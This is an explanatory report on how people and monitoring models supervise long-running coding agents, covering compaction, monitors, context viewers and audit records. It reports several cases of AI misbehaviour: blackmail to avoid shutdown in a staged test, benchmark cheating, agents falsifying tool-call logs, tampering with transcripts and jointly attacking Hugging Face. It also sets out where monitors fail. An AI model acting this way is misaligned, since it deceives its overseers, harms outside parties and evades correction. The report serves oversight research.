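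Asking for citations doesn't reliably show which text the model is using either. Cohen-Wang and colleagues distinguish between passages that support a statement and passages that caused the model to make it. An agent could cite the file listing to justify its caution even though it asked only because of the rule. Models may also be poor at pointing to the right place. In *One Fact, Many Places*, only 18% of the usable boxes that the vision model Qwen2.5-VL drew on a page overlapped any copy of the relevant fact, though this may partly reflect difficulty drawing boxes.

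The reasoning a model writes before it acts should be better evidence, because it can influence the action. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this reasoning mentions the inputs that changed an answer. The researchers added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain option. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1's did 39% of the time.

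Both models date from early 2025, and newer ones may do better. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan and colleagues, 2025) included tests that change an input and check whether the model's reasoning reveals the effect of the change. Across all its tests, it found most frontier models fairly easy to monitor, though not perfectly so, and longer reasoning generally made them easier to monitor.

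Gurnee and colleagues also report a case in which a model's stated reasoning included something that did affect its behaviour. They gave Sonnet 4.5 a staged scenario in which it could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. In 71% of runs, it wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was a test, and it never attempted blackmail. After the researchers suppressed the activation patterns for words such as "fake" and "fictional", the model mentioned a test in only 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. Its belief that it was being tested was therefore one reason it had behaved well, as someone reading the reasoning might have suspected.

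When the model's reasoning mentions an input, the supervisor has a useful clue about what the model is using. But she shouldn't assume an input had no effect just because the reasoning doesn't mention it, especially if she sees only a summary of the reasoning.

An explanation is most useful when it's specific enough to test. If the agent says it asked for permission because of the rule from step 3, an operator running an open model can remove the rule and every restatement of it, repeat the step several times, and see whether the agent still asks. This takes much less work than searching the whole context for the cause. The test is harder on Anthropic's newest models, because removing the rule invalidates all the reasoning the model wrote after it. The operator would have to remove that reasoning too, and then couldn't tell which removal had changed the agent's behavior.

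## How much do people and monitoring models catch in long transcripts?

A removal test explains one action, but someone first has to notice that the action needs explaining, usually by reading the transcript. Just before the compaction, the worked session's context holds 180,000 tokens, or about 135,000 words. A supervisor reading at 240 words a minute, roughly how fast adults read ordinary English prose, would need 9.4 hours to get through it. She could skip most of a test log, but code and error messages take longer per word than prose.

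The agent works much faster than a supervisor can read. Each step adds about 1,900 words, which take nearly eight minutes to read. If the agent takes 30 seconds per step, it reaches the compaction after 33 minutes. By then, a supervisor who started at the first step has read four of the 66 steps. Two minutes later, at step 70, the agent asks to delete the test data. She still has almost an hour of reading left before she reaches the file listing that would give her reason to refuse.

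At the start of 2026, Claude Code rarely worked for half an hour without a pause. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) timed how long it works before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median was about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of stretches lasted more than 45 minutes by January, while the same cutoff was under 25 minutes the previous autumn. But a session can contain many of these stretches, and pauses don't reduce the amount of text.

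### What supervisors approve

Many supervisors read the permission prompts and little else. Claude Code used to ask by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests. Most of the commands were probably harmless, so this figure alone doesn't prove that people weren't paying attention. However, users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval. A plan is a single document in plain language, while the prompts are mostly shell commands that interrupt people dozens of times a day. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the result "approval fatigue".

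Many users also turn the prompts off. In June 2026, almost half of those who used Claude Code from the command line had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking. Many of these rules covered any Python program, which allows nearly anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks bypassed.

People use automatic approval more often as they gain experience. In the autonomy study, new users let Claude run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. Anthropic interprets this as a shift toward letting Claude work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

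This is a sensible way to supervise an agent if problems are visible. The most common reasons for interrupting were to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%) and because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). A supervisor can notice these problems on the screen. She is much less likely to notice that a summary has left out a rule she gave, because an agent that has lost a rule can still sound confident.

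To find out whether people read permission prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. If the agent in the worked session asked permission at every step, its request at step 70 would fall in the later range.

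An engineer might be more careful with her company's code than the testers were, because they worked in an environment built for the study and had nothing of their own to lose. Anthropic also used the result to justify auto mode, which began replacing the prompts in August 2026. In auto mode, a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) checks each tool call and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment.

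The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89.0%, and did equally well in long and short sessions. The testers caught only six of the commands it missed, so adding their judgement would have raised the catch rate to 89.6%.

These commands were recognizably dangerous even without context. Deleting a directory of old test data looks routine unless the classifier has been told that the supervisor asked to be consulted first, or that another project needs the data. Such background information seems to matter in practice. When Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions, the classifier missed 12% of them. After Anthropic gave it more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository was public, the miss rate fell to 7%.

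Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This gap is harder to interpret than the experiment's results, because users chose their own mode and may have used the two modes for different work.

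### How automated readers work

Auto mode checks actions one at a time. Other tools have a language model read whole transcripts, usually afterwards, and report anything a person should look at.

If a transcript doesn't fit in the reading model's context window, the software first splits it into pieces. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Scout* describes an open-source tool, developed with AISI, that can do this and can also handle compactions and sessions with several agents. Splitting can hide a violation. If "ask before deleting" is in the first piece and the deletion is in the second, a model that reads only the second piece can't tell that the deletion broke a rule. An operator who knows the standing rules can avoid this by attaching them to every piece.

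The reading model then needs instructions. In Docent, a tool from the nonprofit research lab Transluce, the user writes a question and the model applies it to each transcript separately. One of Transluce's example questions is whether the agent tried to open files that don't exist and, if so, why. By default, the model labels each transcript "match" or "no match" and explains the label with citations. A later step groups the results, for instance by the cause of the failure.

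A written question works only if the user knows what to look for. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, describes a more open-ended approach that Anthropic developed when it gave Claude the ability to operate a computer. A model summarises each interaction, then summarises those summaries. A reviewer reads the top-level summary first and opens the lower layers where something looks wrong. This can reveal misuse made up of many actions that each look harmless, such as an account that clicks on advertisements all day. Sumers and colleagues call it early research.

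Accuracy figures for this approach are modest. When researchers used language models to detect unsafe actions by computer-using agents, accuracy averaged 77%, and summarising in layers improved it by up to 13%. They still considered the monitoring unreliable. (Their models are no longer current, and newer ones may well do better.)

Citations let a person check a claim without rereading the session. A reviewer who sees "the agent deleted a directory without asking" can open the cited passage and read the command. But Transluce warns that each step in Docent can cite only what it received directly. If the first step reads a transcript and the second reads only the first step's summary, the second can cite the summary but not the command. To find the command, the reviewer has to follow Docent's saved plan back to the original run.

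The time saved can be large. In one of AISI's case studies, nine models attempted 71 hacking exercises ten times each, producing 6,390 transcripts, many of them over 10,000 words long. If each were 10,000 words long, a person would need about 4,400 hours to read them all.

Suppose 1% of these transcripts, or 64, contain cheating. A model that catches 90% of the cheating and wrongly flags 5% of the other transcripts would report 58 real cases and 316 false alarms. If each report cited a 200-word passage, a person could check them all in about five hours. Only one report in six would be real, but five hours of checking is reasonable when the alternative is two years of reading. The person would not see the six cases that the model missed.

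These error rates are invented, and real ones depend on the question. Inspect Scout can therefore compare the results of a scanner (its name for a reusable search) with people's labels. Meridian Labs also advises users to read some transcripts themselves before writing a scanner.

### What the scores miss

Evaluators have a strong reason to build these tools, because a test score reveals very little about how an agent got its result. AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* notes that average pass rates can hide important differences. An agent may fail because the software has a bug or because the model refuses the task, and neither failure measures its ability. Transcripts can also show that an agent has misreported its progress, which AISI considers relevant to safety.

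In 2025, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a Princeton-led project, ran agents built on nine models through nine benchmarks, for a total of 21,730 runs, and used language models to help inspect the logs. Some agents had searched for the benchmark on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets, instead of solving the task. Others had misused credit cards while booking flights. Ordinary scoring would count an answer found online as a success, and might not reflect how an agent had paid for a ticket.

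*Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* reports that staff at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) similarly used automated readers to find and fix cases of cheating in CAISI's own tests. A supervisor who judges a coding agent by whether the tests pass has the same problem as these evaluators, usually without a team to read the logs.

### Asking the right question

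Monitoring models can overlook plain evidence in the transcripts they read. In *The Oversight Gap*, Xu (2026) simulated a service that holds personal data for many customers. The assistant gave a customer her own data in some sessions and someone else's in others. Monitoring models had to decide whether each session was safe to release.

In the easiest version, the leaked value was obviously the wrong type, such as a blood group given as a delivery address. A 20-line program caught every leak without blocking any clean session. Nine language models averaged 60.9%, where guessing would score 50%. Xu then added one instruction to check whether the value was the right kind for the requested field. For the seven models tested with both prompts, the average rose from 58.9% to 83.8%. The models could recognise a blood group but mostly didn't check the value's type until instructed to.

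The hardest version was impossible for a monitor that saw only one session, because the leaked value looked just like the customer's own and nothing in the transcript showed whose it was. When Xu let the models answer that they couldn't verify the session, they gave that answer only 12.6% of the time. A supervisor therefore can't assume that the transcript contained enough information to support a monitor's confident verdict.

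Xu reported in September 2026 that two of seven monitors did well on short synthetic sessions but barely beat chance on long ones, while the other five held steady or improved. Operators therefore need to test a monitor on sessions as long as those it will read. Monitors are language models too, so the declines that *LEAPS* and *ATLAS* found in long contexts presumably apply to some of them.

### Why a supervisor's summary can fail like the agent's

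A summary would shorten the supervisor's 9.4 hours of reading, but it loses information for the same reason the agent's summary does. If it reduces both "the user approved the deletion" and "nobody approved the deletion" to "removed old test data", the supervisor learns that the data is gone but not that the agent broke her rule.

Xu gives a formula that makes this more precise. Balanced accuracy is the average of two shares: the violations a monitor catches and the clean sessions it lets through. For any monitor, it is at most

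½ + ½ × TV,

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how different the text from violating sessions is from the text of clean ones. It runs from 0, when both kinds of session produce the same texts equally often, to 1, when they have no texts in common.

Suppose the full transcripts always show whether the supervisor approved the deletion. Then TV is 1, and a perfect monitor could score 100%. If the monitor reads only summaries, it may lose some of this information. Suppose every summary includes the deletion, but only 30% of the summaries of violating sessions include the fact that nobody approved it. TV falls to 0.3, so the best possible score is 65%. Using a more capable model to read the same summaries can't raise this limit.

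The model that writes the summary may also prioritise the wrong information. In real coding sessions, the agents' summaries kept features far better than instructions to pause or ask. A summary for a busy manager could easily have the same bias, because "the agent fixed the login bug" sounds more newsworthy than "the agent skipped a review". To recognise a violation, the manager needs both the rule and the action. If the summary keeps each with 80% probability, independently, it keeps both only 64% of the time.

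The supervisor's one big advantage over the agent is that she can choose the question in advance. In the Alice and Bob problem, Alice can answer in one bit if she knows that Bob will ask only whether the agent deleted anything without permission. She can also add a citation, which Bob can check if the operator kept the full transcript. For a known rule, asking a direct question about the transcript is therefore much safer than relying on a general summary. A general summary is more useful for problems that nobody thought to ask about, provided the writer happens to include them.

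### The Hugging Face investigation

Investigators faced these difficulties on a large scale in August 2026. The previous month, OpenAI had been testing the hacking skills of agents that were supposed to work separately. About 1,200 of them communicated on an unauthorised message board, posting over 70,000 messages and files, and around 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) explains that many of the agents had been given impossible tasks by mistake, and that the attack grew out of their search for ways to fool the automatic scorer.

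Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning, which few outside auditors get. Most were extremely long, often many millions of tokens. Even at one million tokens each, reading them all would take a person about 68,000 hours, or 34 years of full-time work.

The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 of free computing credit. They developed twelve questions, such as whether an agent had tried to alter its own transcript. For each question, the model went through every context window in the collection, listed the relevant entries, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Other agents read the highest-rated entries and some random samples, then wrote reports. The investigators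 checked selected passages themselves and read many of the messages.

This method found things that a small team could not have found by hand. For example, a search for agents that had tried to warn a human found none, though between three and six had briefly considered it.

The answers depended heavily on how the investigators phrased the questions. A search using a narrow definition suggested that at least 20% of the agents were interested in tampering with their transcripts, while earlier, looser searches had put the figure at around 50%. A general search for deception missed that some agents had falsified the record of their tool calls. The investigators noticed the falsification during follow-up work and added a specific search for it, which found 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. That search still missed some cases, including falsification by the agent that had set up the main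 message board.

The analysis agents also made mistakes that took time to notice. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. They often accepted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code with a harmless-sounding description, and the analysis agent's account didn't make clear that this was deceptive. A second analysis agent suggested that even this account might have been too harsh, because other agents on the message board had approved the change.

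The analysis agents produced well over a thousand pages for the investigators to check. Reading them would take about 35 hours at 500 words a page, and the investigators also had to question OpenAI's staff, run new searches and write their own report. They did not have time to use much of the analysis from three of the twelve searches, including the one on how agents had evaded security checks. METR thinks a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of the agents' errors, but nobody could have read the material by hand in six days.

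METR could not explain why a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment early on July 12. The falsified calls it found were small, obvious tests, but it could not rule out subtler ones. A small part of the activity was also missing from the records. OpenAI had deactivated the model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack, so METR could not question it.

GPT-5.6 Sol ran most of the remaining 5%, so the investigators relied on a model that had taken part in the attack to tell them what happened. They did not catch it lying, but they were not confident they would have noticed if it had. They also worried that reading so many transcripts of agents working together might make it more inclined to cover for the agents.

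## Which tools show the active context while an agent is working?

METR's investigators had six days to study agents that had already stopped, but a supervisor who receives a deletion request at step 70 may have a minute to respond. She mainly needs to know whether her rule and the file listing are still in the model's context.

An ordinary terminal shows only part of the active context. Anthropic's *Explore the context window* simulates a short Claude Code session, with typical token counts, and marks which parts the user can see. Just before compaction, the simulated session totals about 22,200 tokens. The terminal shows about a sixth of that in full, mainly the user's messages, Claude's answers and the changes to files. Just under half appears only as a line such as "Read auth.ts", and the rest doesn't appear at all. When Claude Code compacts the session, the user sees the message "Conversation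 compacted" but not the summary.

Context viewers are programs that display the active context or an estimate of it. Some run inside the harness, some run on the connection between the harness and the provider, and others work from session logs.

### Viewers inside the harness

A viewer inside the harness has access to each request before the harness sends it. Letta's *Context Window Viewer* describes one for a platform for building agents with long-term memory. The viewer displays the system instructions, the tool definitions, the memory blocks that the agent can rewrite, a running summary of older events and the message history, with a token count for each component. A supervisor could open the summary and look for her rule.

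The documentation describes the message history as a complete audit trail of what the agent has processed, but also says that the platform removes old messages from the context when the window is full. A supervisor reading the history would therefore have to find out whether a message is still in the context or only in storage.

Coding agents usually show less. Claude Code's /context command gives token counts by category. *Understanding Claude Code's /context command* (Willems, 2026) includes sample output from a session that has used 17,000 of 200,000 tokens, including 3,200 for the system prompt and 11,600 for the built-in tools. Those two categories total 14,800 tokens, close to the 15,000 in the worked session. *pi-context-usage* adds a similar command to pi, another coding agent. In its sample output, 29,400 of 31,400 tokens are in a single category, "Messages", though a second command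 breaks this down by turn.

*SeeCtx*, a code library for developers who build their own agents, compares the stored contexts of two steps and lists the sections that were added, removed or changed. It also lists the files that were available when the harness assembled the context, including those that never reached the model. This could help explain a mistake, since the text of a request doesn't show what the harness left out.

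None of these viewers can show text that the provider adds or encrypts after the harness has sent its request.

### Viewers that intercept requests

*ContextSpy* works with agents whose harness the user can't change. The user installs a security certificate that lets the program decrypt the traffic, then starts the coding agent through the program. ContextSpy copies each request on its way to the provider, sorts the tokens into eight categories, and shows the results live in a browser. The user can also open the raw text. In Lewis's Django run, such a program would have shown the shortened tool result that the model received, not the full one in the saved record.

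The tool infers some of what it displays. It counts tokens with a tokenizer made for OpenAI's models, so its figures for Claude are estimates. It also has to work out which requests belong to the same conversation, because a session can split into several branches, and it labels each link as exact or inferred. It can then list the blocks of text that stayed, appeared, disappeared or changed between one request and the next, but it can't determine why the harness removed a block.

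An intercepting viewer also cannot show text that the provider adds or encrypts. It may show very little if the harness relies on conversation history stored by the provider, because a request can then contain little more than the newest message. It also shows only the agents that the user has routed through it. For example, the instructions cover the command-line version of Codex but not the desktop app.

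The developer recommends using the tool for dedicated profiling sessions, not as a permanent monitor. It stores the full text of every request on the user's computer until the user archives the session, so running it all year could create a security problem.

### Viewers that read session logs

*agtrace* is the easiest of these tools to add because it reads the log files that Claude Code, Codex and Gemini already write. It runs in a second terminal and shows a colour-coded bar of how full the context is, trends in token use, and the agent's tool calls as they happen.

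A log is a transcript, so a viewer has to work out which parts of it are still in the model's context. Claude Code makes this fairly easy for compaction. *Claude Code Compaction Viewer* explains that each compaction leaves a marker in the log, which records the token count beforehand and whether the compaction was automatic or manual, followed by the full summary. The viewer jumps from marker to marker and prints the summaries. This may be the quickest way for a Claude Code user to check whether a summary kept her rule.

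Other changes are harder to reconstruct. According to *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a survey of coding agents' source code, OpenCode first replaces long tool outputs older than the most recent 40,000 tokens with truncation markers. If each step of the worked session included 2,000 tokens of tool output, only the last 20 steps would keep theirs. A viewer that read the complete log without applying the same rule would show the file listing from step 12 as still in context after OpenCode had removed it.

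Some log readers have to infer compactions from token counts alone. SyFI TraceLab, a University of Washington project, looks for steps where the input falls by at least 64,000 tokens from a level near the session's maximum. This would catch the compaction in the worked session, where the input falls by 163,000 tokens. It would miss a cut the model made after step 7, like the early ones in the NVIDIA study, because the context would hold only 32,500 tokens then.

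| Source of the data | What the viewer can read | What it must infer | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the harness | The assembled request, and potentially what the harness left out | Often the tokens per category | Text the provider adds or encrypts |
| Intercepted requests | The exact request and response | Tokens per category, and which requests belong together | Text the provider adds, encrypts or stores, and the harness's reasons |
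| Session logs | Messages, tool results and any recorded compactions | Which logged text the model still has | Anything the harness doesn't log |

### What the supervisor should see

If the summary in the worked session had dropped both "ask before deleting" and the file listing, the main displays would show the following.

| Display | After step 66, before compaction | After compaction |
|---|---|---|
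| Fullness gauge | 90% | 8.5% |
| Tokens by category | 15,000 for instructions and tools, 165,000 for history | 15,000 for instructions and tools, 2,000 for the summary |
| The text itself | All 66 steps, including the rule and the listing | The instructions, the tools and a summary with neither |
| Changes between steps | 2,500 tokens added | 165,000 tokens removed, 2,000 added |
| Compaction events | None | One, at 180,000 tokens, with a link to the summary |

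The gauge would show a drastic change, but it would give the same reading if the summary had kept the rule. A summary of 2,000 tokens takes up 1% of the window whatever its content. Token counts by category have the same weakness, because "Ask before deleting" is about four tokens long and the sample output from Claude Code rounds to the nearest hundred.

The gauge can even be falsely reassuring, because a colour-coded bar would presumably switch to its safest colour after the compaction, just when the model had lost the most information. Salle and colleagues point out that the agent can recover its progress from files but not the rule, so its work may not suffer.

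Only the displays that show text can reveal the missing rule. A list of everything removed would be as long as the old history, so the supervisor would do better to read the summary. Reading it takes about six minutes at 240 words a minute. In that time, an agent working at 30 seconds a step would complete another 12 steps unless the harness paused it.

A viewer could save her most of this time by letting her mark a few passages in advance and showing, after each compaction, whether each was still there word for word. Paraphrases are harder to check. If the summary contained "confirm removals with the user", a simple text search would raise a false alarm, so the supervisor or another model would have to judge whether the new wording preserved the rule.

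The harness could also check its own summary. Gemini CLI, the only agent in the source-code survey that did this, runs an extra turn after writing the summary in which the model looks for missing critical information. This is a sensible precaution, but a model that treated the rule as unimportant when writing the summary may do so again when checking it.

### Context Viewer and its topics

Long lists of messages are hard to read even when they are complete. *Context Viewer* (Sriraman, Isaac and colleagues, 2026), a demonstration at ACM CAIS 2026, presents a browser tool that divides a context into meaningful units and sorts them by topic. The tool can also show several contexts side by side.

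nilenso's *Fight context rot with context observability*, by the software company behind the tool, describes how the first version worked. The user exports a conversation log and drops it into the browser. Ordinary code counts the tokens in each message, and a language model divides any message longer than 500 tokens. A second model call reads the conversation and proposes a list of topics, such as "product requirements document" or "assistant reasoning blocks". A third assigns every unit to a topic. The viewer then draws each topic's share of the tokens, with a slider for moving through the conversation, and a model writes comments on how the context grew. Users can change the prompts and run the analysis again.

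The developer tried the viewer on a program that turns product requirements into short descriptions of software features. It listed "project specifications" and "product specifications" as separate topics, but they were one document included under two names because of a typo. The duplication took up about 13% of the context. The program also rewrote whole feature descriptions after each round of feedback, and by the end these rewrites had grown to 41% of the context.

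These discoveries are useful for reducing waste, but they come from the developer's own use of the tool on one project. Sriraman and colleagues also suggest using the tool to evaluate compaction. A supervisor could load the contexts from steps 66 and 67 and see which topics had shrunk or disappeared.

She could still miss that the rule was gone. If she typed it at step 3 in the same message as the task, and the message was under 500 tokens, the first version would not split it, and the viewer might file the whole message under "task". The summary would also have a "task" section, so the topic would appear on both sides of the comparison even though the summary no longer contained the rule.

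The tool was also slow for live supervision. It took about 15 seconds for a conversation of 13,000 tokens and 40 seconds for 35,000. At that rate, the 180,000 tokens in the worked session would take about three and a half minutes, or seven steps of the agent's work. (The model it used, GPT-4o mini, has a 128,000-token window, so analysing the whole conversation at once would require a different model.)

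### When the classifying model makes mistakes

nilenso's *A Short Lesson in Simpler Prompts* (2025) describes several errors produced by the first prompts for Context Viewer. When the developer asked a model to split long messages, it often returned shortened text or summaries instead of the exact words, and asking for exact text didn't fix this. When asked to sort the pieces by topic, the model left some without a topic, created empty topics, and sometimes invented ID numbers for pieces that didn't exist.

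The first problem is especially serious for a context viewer, because a supervisor might read a model's paraphrase and believe it was the text the agent had received.

The developer solved the problem by having the model only suggest where to cut, while ordinary code makes the cuts, so the displayed words come from the log. Separate calls propose the topics and assign the pieces to them. The developer reports that this worked well, but gives no error rate.

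The model can still put a piece under the wrong topic, and how much this matters depends on how the labels are used. If the model mislabelled 2% of a context's 1,000 pieces, a chart of token use would barely change. But if one of those 20 pieces was the supervisor's rule, and it appeared under "completed tasks", she could easily overlook it.

*ContextSpectre* avoids this risk by using only facts recorded in the logs, such as token counts, file paths and compaction markers, rather than guessing at meaning. That makes it more predictable, but it can't detect a prohibition or a paraphrase that has weakened one. It is probably safest to have a model suggest where to look and always show the exact text next to the model's label.

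### Memory Sandbox

A supervisor who finds that her rule is missing also needs a way to restore it. *Memory Sandbox* (Huang, Kamana and colleagues, 2023) proposed an interface for this. It showed each piece of a conversation as an object that the user could edit, delete, move or hide from the model. Hidden pieces stayed visible to the user in grey. The user could also add new pieces, copy them into another conversation, or have GPT-3.5 Turbo combine several into a summary. Clicking on a summary brought back the original messages.

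The aim was to make the interface view match the active context. A user who scrolled up would see old messages in black if the model still had them and in grey if it did not. In the worked session, the supervisor could open the summary after step 66, see that her rule was missing, and add it before the agent continued.

This would be harder with a current agent. Instead of a few dozen chat messages, she would face 66 steps of commands and test logs, along with encrypted blocks she couldn't read. On Anthropic's newest models, changing an old message would also invalidate the reasoning that came after it. Adding the rule at the end would avoid this, but she can already do that by retyping it.

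The design did not quickly become standard. *Insights into User Interface Innovations from a Design Thinking Workshop at deRSE25* (2025) notes that users of chat products still couldn't hide parts of earlier exchanges or reorder messages. Research tools have continued to explore the idea. For example, the tool in *Beyond the Black Box* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) lets users edit a conversation's history to see how a model's answer changes.

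Huang and colleagues left user studies to future work, so it is unclear whether people would use these controls well. A user trying to remove irrelevant text could remove something the model needs.

### Do viewers help people supervise agents?

No published study appears to have tested whether seeing an agent's active context helps people predict its next action, correct it or stop it. Most of the evidence for these tools comes from their makers. The developer of *agtrace*, for example, now always runs it and says it helps them decide when to start a new session and notice when an agent is stuck in a loop. This is plausible for debugging, but it is weak evidence because it comes from one user who also wrote the program. The case for *ContextSpy* is mainly that it reduces costs, and token counts are often enough for that.

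The closest evidence comes from chatbots. *VizCopilot* (2025) is a prototype for company chatbots that retrieve documents before they answer. It shows users the retrieved context, organised by topic, and lets them change it. In the study, this helped users notice and correct unsuitable context, and they learned to write better prompts. It helped less with verification because of problems with close reading and with trust in AI summaries. Choosing documents for one answer is also much easier than following an agent through 66 steps.

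*AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) reports a small controlled study of a dashboard for long-running agents. Eight people each answered 14 or 15 questions about one finished run in the new dashboard and about another in an existing one. They were asked, for example, how the agent had spent its time and which files it had produced. With the new dashboard, people took 90 seconds per question instead of 145 and got 93% right instead of 80%. One participant scored only 50% with the existing dashboard, and without that score its average would have been about 84%.

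Both dashboards offered the same kinds of information, so the study suggests that a better layout helps people find facts faster. But the runs were already over, and nobody had to decide whether to intervene. The participants also had guidance on where to look, which a supervisor facing an unexpected problem wouldn't have.

Zhao and colleagues tested live steering, but with a model steering instead of a person. The steering model checked whether an agent had produced 15 required files and sent it back to work if any were missing. After one check, the average completion rate for a small 4-billion-parameter model rose from 44% to 78%. The scoring program checked only that the files existed, so the result doesn't show whether the agent had followed any rules. They leave live steering by people to future research.

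*MUSE* (2026) has a study design closer to real supervision. It compares a data-science agent's raw output with an interface that offers layered summaries, warnings about suspicious steps and a way to revise the work. The agents run on both a weaker and a stronger Claude model so that participants encounter different kinds of mistakes. However, the interface organises the agent's work, so the study tests whether people benefit from seeing the workflow more clearly. The interface would not necessarily show that a rule was missing.

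*View-oriented Conversation Compiler for Agent Trace Analysis* (2026) describes a tool that converts raw logs into several linked views with consistent line numbers. When a model used these views to learn from earlier runs, agents solved more tasks on the AppWorld benchmark. People may well benefit from clearer logs too, but they read much more slowly than models and get tired, so tests with models as the readers can't replace tests with people.

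Researchers could fairly easily test directly whether a context viewer helps supervisors by using the mailbox experiment from Wang and colleagues, in which some agents deleted emails after the summary had dropped the user's rule. They could show supervisors the session just after the compaction, give half of them a context viewer, and ask them all whether the agent was about to delete anything. They could then let the agent continue and count how many supervisors in each group restored the rule or stopped the agent before it deleted an email.

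## Can an auditor reconstruct what the model saw when it acted?

A context viewer only helps a supervisor who has it open while the agent works. Suppose nobody had it open when the agent in the worked session deleted the test data directory at step 80 without asking, and another team noticed three months later. An auditor can see from the list of actions and approvals that the agent deleted the directory without approval. He can't see whether "ask before deleting" was still in the active context, so he can't tell whether the operator should replace the model or repair the compaction.

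For that, the auditor needs the exact text of the request at step 80. He also needs the model version and the settings, such as the effort level, because changing either can lead to different actions from the same text. If the agent relied on a retrieved document, he needs the document as it stood that day, since someone may have edited it afterwards.

### Five conditions for an audit

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) sets out five conditions that an agent's records must meet before an auditor can reach a defensible verdict.

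| Condition | The auditor's question | What it requires in the worked session |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | The full deletion command and its result |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | Any earlier attempts, refusals, retries and approvals |
| Policy checkability | Did it comply? | Every field needed to decide whether someone approved the deletion |
| Responsibility attribution | Who or what was responsible? | The chain from the supervisor through the agents to the tool |
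| Evidence integrity | Can the record be trusted? | Protection against unnoticed edits |

They also prove a simple result about the third condition. If a rule depends on a field that the log never records, nobody can tell from the log whether the agent broke the rule, however many events are logged. For example, if the log doesn't record approvals, nobody can tell from it whether a deletion was approved.

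The same reasoning applies to the active context, although the framework doesn't list it as a separate condition. The framework focuses on actions such as tool calls, approvals and handoffs between agents. An operator could record all of these and still not know whether the model ignored the rule or the compactor removed it from the context. To find out, the operator would have to treat the compactor as part of the chain of responsibility and record its inputs and outputs.

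Nian and colleagues assessed 11 earlier works, including safety benchmarks, runtime controls and a survey of monitoring tools, and none covered all five conditions. Only two offered any protection against undetected edits. The paper also cites a scan of six prominent open-source agent projects, which produced 617 security findings, 269 of them critical. The scan is only indirect evidence about logging, because a project can have insecure tools and excellent logs.

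Keeping better records needn't slow an agent down much. A program that checks each tool call before it runs and signs a record of it added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, while a model call typically takes 1 to 30 seconds. The researchers developed both this program and the scanner, and they haven't yet done a complete audit of a deployed system.

### Why a lost origin stays lost

Some of the text in an agent's context may come from a session months earlier. In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) surveyed 435 works related to agents that keep information between sessions. Only 88 touched on auditing at all, compared with 269 on retrieval, and the survey calls the work on auditing sparse and "shallow where it exists". (The collection is a selection, so the proportions are rough.)

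Ding and colleagues argue that each stored memory should carry details such as its sources, who authorised it and where the agent may use it. Most memory systems explicitly store only the content. Suppose an agent's memory contains the sentence "old test data can be deleted". The supervisor may have said so, or the agent may have read it in a file written by a stranger. If the system kept only the sentence, an auditor can't tell from it which of these happened. The auditor could search old transcripts for the source, if the operator kept them, but might find several candidates.

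This loss appears to be common. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites tests of systems that merge memories. In 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model, the merged memory kept a claim but lost the source's limits on using it. Storing an authority label with each memory eliminated the resulting unauthorised actions.

### A record that is sufficient

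An operator could keep every request in full, but each one repeats almost all of the one before. Hashes avoid the repetition. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns any text into a 32-byte number. The same text always gives the same number, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts that share one. The harness could keep its record as follows:

1. Before each request, it splits the text into pieces, such as a message or a tool result, and calculates each piece's hash. It stores any new piece under its hash.
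2. It writes a record of the request, with the hashes in order, a hash of the complete request, the model version, the settings and the time.
3. It stores the response in the same way and links it to the request.
4. At each compaction, it records the hashes of everything the compactor received, the compactor's model and prompt, and the hash of the summary.
5. It includes in every record the hash of the previous record, so that a later edit breaks the chain.

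To rebuild the context at step 80, the auditor looks up the request, joins its pieces in order and checks the result against the complete hash. In the worked session, this gives him 49,500 tokens to search for the rule. If the rule isn't there, he checks the compaction after step 66. Finding the rule in the compactor's input but not in its summary would show that the compactor lost it.

The 66 requests before that compaction, plus the request for the summary, total about 6.5 million tokens, or 26 megabytes. Only 180,000 of those tokens are distinct, so storing each piece once reduces the text to roughly 720 kilobytes, about 36 times less. If the fixed instructions form two pieces and each step adds three, the 67 lists contain 6,767 hashes, which add about 217 kilobytes. The text and lists together are still about 28 times smaller than the complete requests.

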